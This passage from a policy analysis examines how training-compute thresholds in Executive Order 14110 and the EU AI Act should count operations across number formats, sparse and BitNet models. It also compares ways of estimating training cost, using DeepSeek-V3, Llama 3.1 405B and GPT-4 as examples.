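| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Operations counted | integer and floating-point | floating-point |
| General threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Effect of passing it | duty to report | rebuttable presumption |
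| Activities counted | no list | examples in Recital 111 |
| Number format | not specified | not specified |
| Estimation method | not specified | not specified |
| Margin of error | not specified | not specified |

Hooker complains that legislators did not choose between theoretical and measured FLOP. She uses "theoretical" for two different quantities, the most operations a processor could perform and the number a model's design implies, but her complaint is justified. An auditor who used peak speed without correcting for utilisation would conclude that a run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation had reached 10²⁵.

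Even defenders of thresholds can easily lose track of the number format. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, assuming $1.80 per hour for an H100. At that price, each chip would have to perform 714 trillion operations per second. That is 72% of its peak in BF16, which is well above the usual range for language models, or 36% of its peak in FP8, which is ordinary.

They also say training compute is difficult to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. This is true of the operations a company performs, but the company can lower the number it reports without making the model any worse, by choosing a more favourable estimation method or leaving out an activity that may not count. Hooker's warning about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, applies mainly to this kind of reporting.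 Clearer definitions would remove much of the problem, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, also recommends them.

### A first filter

Hooker's essay appeared in July 2024, and Heim and Koessler answered it in a version of their paper dated August. By then, supporters of compute thresholds had acknowledged substantial limits to the approach. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommends regulating AI through compute, warns that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it describes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but that each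 correlation is imperfect.

Hooker objects that nobody had justified either number. She argues that scaling laws predict a model's loss, but many specific abilities improve erratically, and some scaling studies rest on fewer than 100 models. She concludes that legislators had no scientific basis for expecting new dangers at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. She also points out that two models with the same training compute receive the same treatment even if only one has had safety training.

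Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter need not mark where danger begins, because regulators can use evaluations of the selected models to decide which precautions to require. This answers the example about safety training, because an evaluation would reveal the difference. It also explains the order of magnitude of the two thresholds. In 2024, 10²⁶ selected models larger than any then known, whose abilities were the hardest to predict, and 10²⁵ selected the largest existing ones. It does not explain why 10²⁵ would be better than 3 × 10²⁵.

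Their paper does not fully address a weakness of such a filter. If the filter selects a harmless model, evaluation corrects the mistake, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches evaluation. The Commission's power to designate models under the AI Act helps only if it learns of the model in time, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold. The case for a first filter therefore still depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is the subject of Hooker's main argument.

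### Small models and inference

Hooker argues that the link between compute and performance is weakening, citing scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Within two years, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. Llama 3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outscored the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

These comparisons are of model size, not training compute. By the formula 6ND, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about as many operations as training one with 176 billion parameters on 680 billion tokens, so a small model that beats a large one may have used as much compute or more. The models also date from different years, so better algorithms and data explain part of the improvement. Heim and Koessler accept that such progress weakens a fixed threshold, but they expect it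 to do so gradually. Hooker's evidence is a good reason to revise the threshold regularly, but it does not show that compute fails to distinguish between models of the same year.

Her argument about inference, the running of a finished model, has gained more support since. A developer can use more operations at this stage by letting the model reason at length, or by generating many answers and selecting the best, without changing the training total. If improvements made after pre-training are worth the five- to twentyfold increase in training compute that both sides cite, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

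Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds with the improved system in mind and adding a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future techniques. They doubt that such techniques would let a model skip several generations, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Counting inference as well would not easily solve this, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The essay also notes that returns can level off, and that a model like GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. It therefore supports Hooker on the direction of the change but does not establish its size.

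*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's objection and adds that distillation can produce a comparable model with much less compute. Hooker claims that compute thresholds completely ignore training on synthetic data from a stronger model. This criticism fits the American order better than the EU AI Act, because the Act's Recital 111 expressly counts the compute used to generate such data.

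### Revising the number or letting it move

Both sides agree that a number fixed in 2023 or 2024 would not last. Heim and Koessler want regulators to consider revising the threshold at least every couple of months, and perhaps more often if progress speeds up. They admit it is uncertain whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but also to raise it, because more small firms and universities can then train models that raise no concern. Export controls are a discouraging precedent for such frequent revision, since changing their formula took years.

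Hooker expects that kind of inertia and prefers a threshold that adjusts itself. Each year, regulators would examine the 5 to 10% of models that scored highest on an index combining compute with other measures of risk. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and moves with wages. Such a rule would always cover some models, and it would also apply to models already in use.

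But the number of models covered by a percentage rule depends on how many are released, so it would not be predictable, as she promises. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5% is ten models, and if they release 2,000, it is 100. The rule would also select the same share of new models whether all of them were dangerous or none were. The main practical advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it in advance, but a company planning a training run could not know next year's threshold.

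The United States later moved away from operation counts for one purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model". Benchmarks are closer to what Hooker wanted, since they measure ability directly. But they require at least a partly trained model, so a company cannot use them before training starts to determine whether it should protect the weights.

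## Number formats and sparse models: what one operation means

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act specifies how many bits an operation must have. Since they were drafted, some developers of large models have moved from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. Many also build models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and some chips can skip multiplications by zero. These changes make training cheaper but also create new ways to miscount operations. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, plausible-looking calculations give totals from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on both sides of the EU's threshold.

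### From 32 bits to 8

Developers use shorter numbers because chips process them faster. Erben and colleagues note that switching from FP32 to FP16, a 16-bit format similar to BF16, can halve training time. They add that the FP32 model performs only marginally better for the same number of operations.

No large model trains entirely in short numbers, though. A training step changes each parameter by a tiny fraction of its value. In the version of FP8 that DeepSeek uses, which has four exponent bits and three bits for the digits, neighbouring values are about 7 to 12% apart, so rounding would erase most of these changes. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in a longer format, usually FP32, add the changes to that, and make a short copy for the matrix multiplications. This is called mixed-precision training, for which Erben and colleagues cite a 2017 paper.

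DeepSeek-V3 is a very large model trained using FP8. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by the company's engineers, states that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training. The main difficulty was outliers. Before converting a group of numbers to FP8, the software divides them by a common scale factor so that the largest fits into the format's range. One very large number therefore pushes the others towards zero. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the company limited this effect by using small groups, with one scale factor for every 128 intermediate values and one for every block of 128 by 128 parameters.

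The H800 chips that DeepSeek used also lost precision in addition, because they kept only about 14 bits when summing the products of FP8 numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved each partial sum to FP32 after every 128 products. An "8-bit operation" in this model is thus an 8-bit multiplication followed by an addition with more bits. DeepSeek kept the embeddings, the output layer, the attention mechanism and a few other components in BF16 or FP32.

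DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models in both formats, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. But when it used the larger blocks for the error signals in the backward pass as well, a 16-billion-parameter model stopped learning properly after about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek did not train a second DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 because comparisons at full size cost too much, so the evidence for the full 14.8 trillion tokens is indirect.

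### Training with 4-bit numbers

A 4-bit floating-point number can have only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format makes these usable by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor and each matrix another scale factor in FP32. Including the 8-bit factor, each number takes up 4.5 bits.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in the 4-bit NVFP4 format and compared it with a version trained in 8-bit FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% in the last fifth, when training makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 62.58% for the 4-bit model and 62.62% for the 8-bit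 model. The 4-bit model was slightly ahead on average in mathematics and about three points behind in programming, a gap that NVIDIA suspects is partly noise.

This model also mixed formats. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16 because training failed when every linear layer used FP4. Linear layers hold most of the model's parameters. The run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula 6ND. NVIDIA says training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops (10²⁵ FLOP or more), so the models that thresholds are meant for use at least 14 times as much compute as this run.

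Later experiments show how much the training recipe affects the gap to BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a new way of handling outliers reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares NVIDIA's 2025 recipe with an improved one on two larger models, each trained on a trillion tokens. The improved recipe left gaps of less than 0.81% in a mixture-of-experts model and less than 1.2% in a dense one, where every parameter is active. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), six ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in FP4 ended between 0.87% and 2.88% above BF16. Those figures come from a single batch of data at the end of each run, so small differences between them mean little. The best of the six kept the last four blocks of the model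 in BF16.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the most relevant case for regulators, describes a large mixture-of-experts model that NVIDIA pre-trained in NVFP4. NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued training each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. A comparison with a complete BF16 run would have been stronger evidence, since each copy had already learned almost everything in 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA relies on earlier findings that switching to BF16 recovers most of the lost precision.

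Converting a gap in loss into training compute makes it easier to judge. If loss scales with compute to the power of −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs about 22% more compute to close the gap, because 1.01²⁰ is 1.22. The last column of the table applies this conversion.

| Source | Model and tokens | Comparison | Loss gap | Extra compute to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
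| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 16 billion, 1.33 trillion | FP8 with BF16 | under 0.25% | under 5% |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 230 billion, 0.9 trillion | FP8 with BF16 | under 0.25% | under 5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion, 10 trillion | NVFP4 with FP8 | just over 1.5% | about 35% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion, 60 billion | NVFP4 with BF16 | 0.59% | 12% |
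| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 512 experts per layer, copies at 5 to 16 trillion | NVFP4 with BF16 | under 0.4% | under 8% |
| *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | 30 billion (3 billion active), 1 trillion | NVFP4 with BF16 | under 0.81% | under 18% |
| *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | 8 billion, 1 trillion | NVFP4 with BF16 | under 1.2% | under 27% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion, 160 billion | FP4 with BF16 | 0.87 to 2.88% | 19 to 76% |

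The conversion is rough, since Kaplan's group worked with much smaller models and the exponent may differ for recent ones. But the order of magnitude is probably right, and it suggests that an 8-bit operation is worth nearly as much as a 16-bit one. A 4-bit operation, with a good training recipe, is worth perhaps three quarters to nine tenths as much as a 16-bit one. Hooker warned in 2024 that lower precision can considerably reduce a model's performance. These results show a smaller effect, at least for training runs that keep their most sensitive parts in higher-precision formats.

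### Active and stored parameters

The parameter-based estimate, 6ND, gives the same total for any number format, whether FP32 or FP4, so the only inputs to check are the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D). For a mixture-of-experts model, N is harder to check than D.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In most of its layers, a small router scores 256 subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token to eight of them. A ninth expert processes every token. The other 248 do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. Attention and some other components are always active, so the model uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, somewhat more than the share of experts it uses.

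The short formula multiplies 6 by the model's 37 billion active parameters and its 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the short formula. Their figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the short formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times the result with active parameters and six times the EU threshold. This mistake is easy to make because people usually quote 671 billion as the model's size. The error grows as models become sparser. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, 22 of the 512 experts in a layer are active, so including them all would multiply the computation counted for the experts by 23.

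Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but the stored parameters still affect what a model can do. Zhao and colleagues claim that mixture-of-experts models match or exceed dense models with an order of magnitude less computation, and they list 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 405B, ten times DeepSeek-V3's figure. If they are right, the two models are comparably able, but the AI Act's presumption covers only Llama 3.1 405B. Counting stored parameters would not correct this, because it would include operations that no chip performed and rank DeepSeek-V3 well above Llama 3.1 405B, whose total is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

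Some models need the opposite correction. A looped model, such as the one in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), runs a token through the same layers more than once, so each stored parameter takes part in several multiplications. Erben and colleagues make the same point about older image models, which apply one set of parameters to many parts of a picture. A legal definition of "active parameters" should therefore count how many times a model uses its parameters for each token, rather than how many different parameters it uses.

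### Peak speeds in mixed formats

The number format greatly affects the hardware-based estimate. DeepSeek pre-trained its model in 2.664 million H800 hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections, which NVIDIA made to comply with export controls. Its peak speed for AI arithmetic appears to be the same as the H100's. Zhao and colleagues report 432 trillion operations per second at 43.73% utilisation, which implies a peak of 988 trillion.

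An auditor who knows only the hours has to assume a utilisation. At 35%, the 16-bit peak gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the 8-bit peak gives 6.6 × 10²⁴. The 8-bit result is about twice the parameter-based estimate, even though the model trained mainly in FP8, because the chips ran well below 35% of their 8-bit peak. Zhao and colleagues calculate utilisation against the 16-bit peak, and their two figures, 38.94% and 43.73%, correspond to about 19% and 22% of the 8-bit peak.

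Peak speed and utilisation therefore have to refer to the same format, so that their product is the speed the chips actually achieved. A regulator who multiplied the published 43.73% utilisation by the 8-bit peak would get 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is double the correct figure and just under the EU threshold.

| Estimate for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6ND with 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
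| 250 billion operations per token | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Hours, 16-bit peak, assumed utilisation of 35% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Hours, 16-bit peak, reported utilisation | 3.7 to 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Hours, 8-bit peak, assumed utilisation of 35% | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Hours, 8-bit peak with sparsity, assumed utilisation of 35% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6ND with all 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek calculated its utilisation from the model's design, so the match between the reported utilisation row and the 250 billion operations row is not an independent check.

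Guesses at utilisation become less reliable as number formats get shorter. Faster multiplication does not speed up other work, such as moving data between chips, so utilisation against the format's own peak tends to fall. By NVIDIA's timings, training Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 reached 55% of the H100's peak for that format, while training it in FP8 reached 43% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was much lower, partly because its experts sit on different chips and tokens have to move between them. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for this communication.

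The mismatch can be extreme with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA rates FP4 multiplication at four times the speed of BF16 on its GB200 chips and six times on its GB300. But training in *Dory1.0-4B* was about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. The model is small, and larger ones may gain more. If a BF16 run achieved 40% of the BF16 peak on chips like the GB200, a 20% faster NVFP4 run would achieve 12% of the 4-bit peak, well below the usual 20 to 60%.

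The same run also switched formats, using NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and BF16 for the remaining 1.5 trillion. NVIDIA recommends this switch to narrow the gap in loss. Erben and colleagues advise using each phase's peak. For *Dory1.0-4B*, on the assumptions above and with a guessed utilisation of 40% in both phases, this would still give 2.8 times the true number of operations, because the guess is far too high for the first phase.

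Erben and colleagues also recommend using the peak for the smallest format when a chip handles several formats at once, for example when one model trains in FP16 while another generates text in FP8 on the same device. They do so because current tools cannot measure how much of the chip each job used. They accept that this may overestimate the total, but consider the error a cautious one. This situation may become more common. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* describes a form of post-training in which the model produces its practice answers in FP8 and learns from them in NVFP4.

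This rule is reasonable for an authority that suspects a developer of hiding a large run, but too crude for deciding who has legal duties. If *Dory1.0-4B*'s developers had applied the 4-bit peak to both phases, their total would have been 3.5 times too high. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the same proportions would then be counted as exceeding the EU threshold. The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid running even a small job in FP4 on their training chips. Requiring them to report the achieved speed directly in operations per second, which they already measure, would avoid the problem.

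### Zeros that chips skip and zeros they multiply

In NVIDIA's 2:4 structured sparsity, a chip stores only the two non-zero parameters of every four, along with their positions, and performs half the multiplications. It therefore processes a matrix of a given size in half the time. Manufacturers advertise this as a doubled peak speed, although the chip performs no more multiplications per second than before.

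Using this sparse peak doubles a hardware-based count. The mistake is easy to miss because the H100's sparse BF16 peak equals its ordinary FP8 peak, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Using the sparse FP8 peak for DeepSeek-V3 at 35% utilisation would give 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

For sparse models, Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters. Their instruction for the hardware-based method is less clear. They call for substituting the corresponding peak performance for this kind of sparsity, which most readers would take to mean the sparse peak from the data sheet. But that figure includes the skipped multiplications, which their rule excludes, so the ordinary peak is the correct one to use.

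By contrast, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer actually uses to produce a finished system, including operations that were not needed in theory. Its examples are multiplying by zero and adding zero as a result of sparsity or dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. The paper argues that the hardware carries out these operations anyway, and that developers often use sparsity and dropout to improve performance.

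The two positions conflict less often than they seem to. The table applies each principle to the main cases.

| Operation | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that the router does not choose | leave out | leave out, because no chip performs it |
| Zero parameters in a 2:4 pattern that the chip skips | leave out | leave out, because no chip performs it |
| Zero parameters that the chip multiplies anyway | leave out | count |
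| Values that dropout has set to zero | not covered by a rule about parameters | count |

A model's legal status can still depend on the disagreement about the third row. Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters, half of them zero, on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all parameters are counted and 6.8 × 10²⁴ if only the non-zero ones are. If the chips did not skip the zeros, the model is above the EU threshold under the principle of Casper and colleagues and below it under the rule of Erben and colleagues.

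Erben and colleagues have the better argument if the count is supposed to indicate ability. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to the model's training, and under the other principle two identical models could have totals that differ by a factor of two because only one developer had chips that skip zeros. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with developers who want a low total. An auditor can observe how long and how fast the chips ran, but would need access to the parameters throughout training to find out how many were zero. A developer could claim a large reduction in its total for zeros that saved no work.

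On balance, counting the operations the chips perform seems the sounder rule. It limits the developer's choice of figures and fits the hardware-based method that Erben and colleagues prefer for regulation. It also gives the same result as their rule when sparsity actually saves computation. Its drawback is that it moderately overestimates compute for developers who use inefficient hardware.

DeepSeek-V3's two utilisation figures come from a similar question. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so it doesn't need about half of the table that relates tokens to one another. Counting only the half it needs gives a utilisation of 38.94%, while counting the whole table gives 43.73%. For the same training run at the same speed, this changes the total from 3.7 to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A standard has to choose one convention, and counting only the needed half is better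 if the software skips the rest.

### BitNet and the figure of 0.16ND

It is harder to say what counts as one operation when a model replaces most multiplications with something simpler. In *BitNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained language models from scratch with one-bit parameters in their linear layers. Each parameter is plus or minus one, so multiplying by it at most changes the sign. They report that the loss of these models follows a scaling law similar to that of full-precision models. A later version, described in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), also allows zero, which gives each parameter three possible values, or about 1.58 bits.

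Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall to 0.16 for large BitNet models. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they use energy figures of 7.66 picojoules for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 0.20 for BitNet's, and divide six by the ratio of the two, 38.3. In the same passage, they recommend counting the operations that such a model actually performs. But the 0.16 figure reflects the energy the arithmetic uses, and using less energy per addition does not reduce the number of additions.

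Counting operations gives a much higher coefficient than the figure of 0.16. The six operations in 6ND are three pairs, each a multiplication and an addition. The pair in the forward pass and the pair that carries the error back both multiply by a parameter, so if the parameter is plus or minus one, only their additions remain. The third pair computes the correction by multiplying intermediate values by errors. Neither of these is limited to one bit, so both operations remain, for a total of four per parameter and token. Even if a third of the parameters were zero and the chip skipped them, the coefficient would be about 3.3, some twenty times higher than 0.16.

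The saving in training may be smaller still. The footnote that derives 0.16ND describes it as an estimate for inference, which has no backward pass and would start from 2ND. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model released in separate versions for training and inference. The training version has master weights in BF16, and the 1.58-bit weights are for inference only. A developer who trains such a model on ordinary chips, with ordinary matrix multiplications, performs about as many operations as for any other model of that size.

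An energy ratio also changes with the circumstances. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times from the BitNet paper, which would put the coefficient between 0.68 and 0.15. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* estimates a saving of 71.4 times for matrix multiplication, which would make it 0.08. The same paper finds that a BitNet model with 70 billion parameters needs less energy than a conventional one with 13 billion, so counting by energy would rank the larger model below the smaller one.

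A BitNet model with the parameters and training data of Llama 3.1 405B would total 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 0.16ND, a tenth of the EU threshold, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ at 6ND. Ma and colleagues report that their model, with 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, performs about as well as leading full-precision models of similar size. If that also held for larger models, counting at 0.16ND would exempt a model as capable as those above the threshold. Nobody has yet shown that it does, and 2 billion parameters is far below the size that concerns regulators.

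### Three definitions of an operation

These cases leave a legislator with three possible definitions. The first counts raw operations equally, regardless of how many bits each uses. The second weights operations by their number of bits, as the export controls do for chips in Total Processing Performance. The third counts full-precision equivalents, the operations the same model would have needed with ordinary multiplications. The table gives all three counts for three models, with a 16-bit operation as the unit for the weighted count.

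| Model | Raw operations | Weighted by bits | Full-precision equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (mainly FP8) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model (mainly NVFP4) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 3.2 to 4.8 × 10²² | unclear | 4.8 × 10²² |

Weighting by bits helps auditors if halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. A cluster that runs for a month at the same utilisation then produces the same weighted total in every format, so the auditor does not need to know which format the developer used. NVIDIA's newer chips no longer follow this pattern exactly. FP4 numbers are a quarter as long as BF16 numbers but run six times as fast on the GB300. Six-bit numbers run no faster than eight-bit ones.

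A weighted rule would also need more definitions than a raw count. An NVFP4 number has four bits, or 4.5 with its share of the scale factor, and the chip adds up the products in longer formats. In BitNet, the parameters and the values they act on have different lengths. For NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, the calculation in the table weights 84% of the operations at a quarter and the rest at one, as if the whole model consisted of linear layers. A precise total would require listing the formats used in every part of the model.

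The bigger objection is that weighting operations by bit length does not match the evidence on model ability. A developer who moved from BF16 to FP4 could perform four times as many operations before reaching a weighted threshold. On the conversion used earlier, each would contribute perhaps three quarters to nine tenths as much as a 16-bit one, so the developer could train a considerably better model without new duties. Weighting makes sense for export controls because they rate what a machine can do in a given time. A training total should reflect how much the model has learned, which so far depends much more on the number of operations than on their bit length.

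Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend counting all operations equally, whether in FP32, FP16 or FP8. Their evidence covered formats down to 8 bits. The 4-bit results suggest that the rule can be extended to 4-bit formats with a small error compared with the average factor of 1.4 between the two estimation methods in Erben and colleagues' comparison. The rule would slightly overcount, because a 4-bit operation is worth a little less. The case for equal counting would weaken if developers moved to even shorter formats and the loss gap grew.

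Full-precision equivalents give the same total as raw operations for FP8 and FP4, where each short multiplication replaces one long multiplication. The two totals differ only when a design removes multiplications. Erben and colleagues reject full-precision equivalents for BitNet and count the actual operations instead, but the equivalents may be the safer choice there because a developer would know the total in advance from 6ND. They would also avoid disputes over whether changing a sign is an operation or whether the remaining additions are floating-point. Using full-precision equivalents for sparse models would be a mistake, because the "ordinary" version of DeepSeek-V3 could be one in which all 671 billion parameters are active. A workable standard could count raw operations in general and use 6ND, with active parameters, for any model whose developers have replaced multiplication with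 simpler arithmetic.

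## 2024–2026: counting development cost

An hour on a rented chip costs the same whether the chip works in BF16 or FP4, so a limit set in dollars does not require a definition of an operation. American state legislators have proposed dollar limits several times since 2024, mostly paired with a count of operations. They then had to define cost, which is no easier. One study's estimates for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20, depending on whether they include the chips' full purchase price or only their loss in value. A fixed dollar limit also allows more computing each year as the price of computing falls.

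### Three ways to price a model

The simplest method treats every developer as a tenant, even one that owns its chips:

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated training costs from historical cloud prices, matched to the chip type and provider each developer probably used. They expect this method to overstate the cost of the largest models, because their developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

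Their preferred method starts from the purchase price of a chip, with its share of the server and the network. The chips remain usable afterwards, so the method charges a training run only with the value they lose while it lasts. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after a year:

cost ≈ value per chip at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

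Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss, which compounds to a 28% loss in a chip's first year. Electricity is an additional cost.

The result depends heavily on the age of the chips. Epoch AI puts the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000. Cottier and colleagues' average mark-ups of 64% for the rest of the server and 23% for the network raise this to about $60,500. The table uses that value for Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours and excludes electricity.

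| Pricing method | Per chip-hour | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, at an illustrative $2 | $2.00 | $62 million |
| Loss in value, new chips | $2.23 | $69 million |
| Loss in value, chips one year old | $1.61 | $50 million |
| Loss in value, chips two years old | $1.17 | $36 million |
| Purchase price spread evenly over six years | $1.15 | $36 million |

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The purchase price is useful for judging who can afford to enter the field, and the $40 million for judging what one model costs a company that will use the chips again.

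Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those based on the hardware's loss in value, but the ratio varies. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million by both methods, with rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The number of hours is uncertain because it rests largely on vague public statements by xAI, but an error there would affect both methods alike. A regulator therefore could not use a fixed factor to convert one kind of cost into the other.

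The third method estimates the cost of the whole project. Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute used in the final training run by 1.2 to 4 to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They estimate staff costs from the contributor lists in published papers, usually assuming that each person spent about a fifth of their time on the model. For the four models they examined, staff made up 29 to 49% of the total cost, including equity, and energy only 2 to 6%. The method still excludes the cost of buying training data and of data-centre buildings, and they do not yet recommend it as the default.

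Company accounts suggest that the final run is a smaller part of the total than those multipliers imply. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed their shares. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. These percentages are less precise than they look. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

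These shares imply totals of 4 to 10 times the final runs, but the totals include basic research and models that the companies never released. Deciding how much of a total belongs to any one model takes judgment. An experiment that fails in January may help improve three models by December, and neither financial records nor chip usage data show how to divide its cost among them.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

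The best-known cost figure in the field uses the first method. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies the hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so it did not actually pay the rent used in the calculation. The company stated that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", which test a design by changing one part at a time. The calculation also omits salaries, data and the cost of buying the cluster.

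In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and its costs drew worldwide attention. Casper and colleagues refer to V3's "widely quoted $6 million budget", but the figure is not a budget. Comparing it with the $800 million cost of GPT-4's hardware would make V3 seem about 140 times cheaper. GPT-4's comparable figure is $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity, or perhaps $80 million at rental prices, which still makes V3 7 to 14 times cheaper.

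Ratios from other companies give a rough idea of what a fuller account would add. Cottier and colleagues' multiplier for experiments and failed attempts would raise DeepSeek's computing cost to between $6.7 million and $22 million. If the final run made up the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be $25 million to $45 million. At the H100 value used above, buying 2,048 chips with servers and network would cost $124 million, although DeepSeek may have paid a different price for its H800s. These figures show how much the total depends on which expenses are counted, but they are not estimates of what DeepSeek actually spent.

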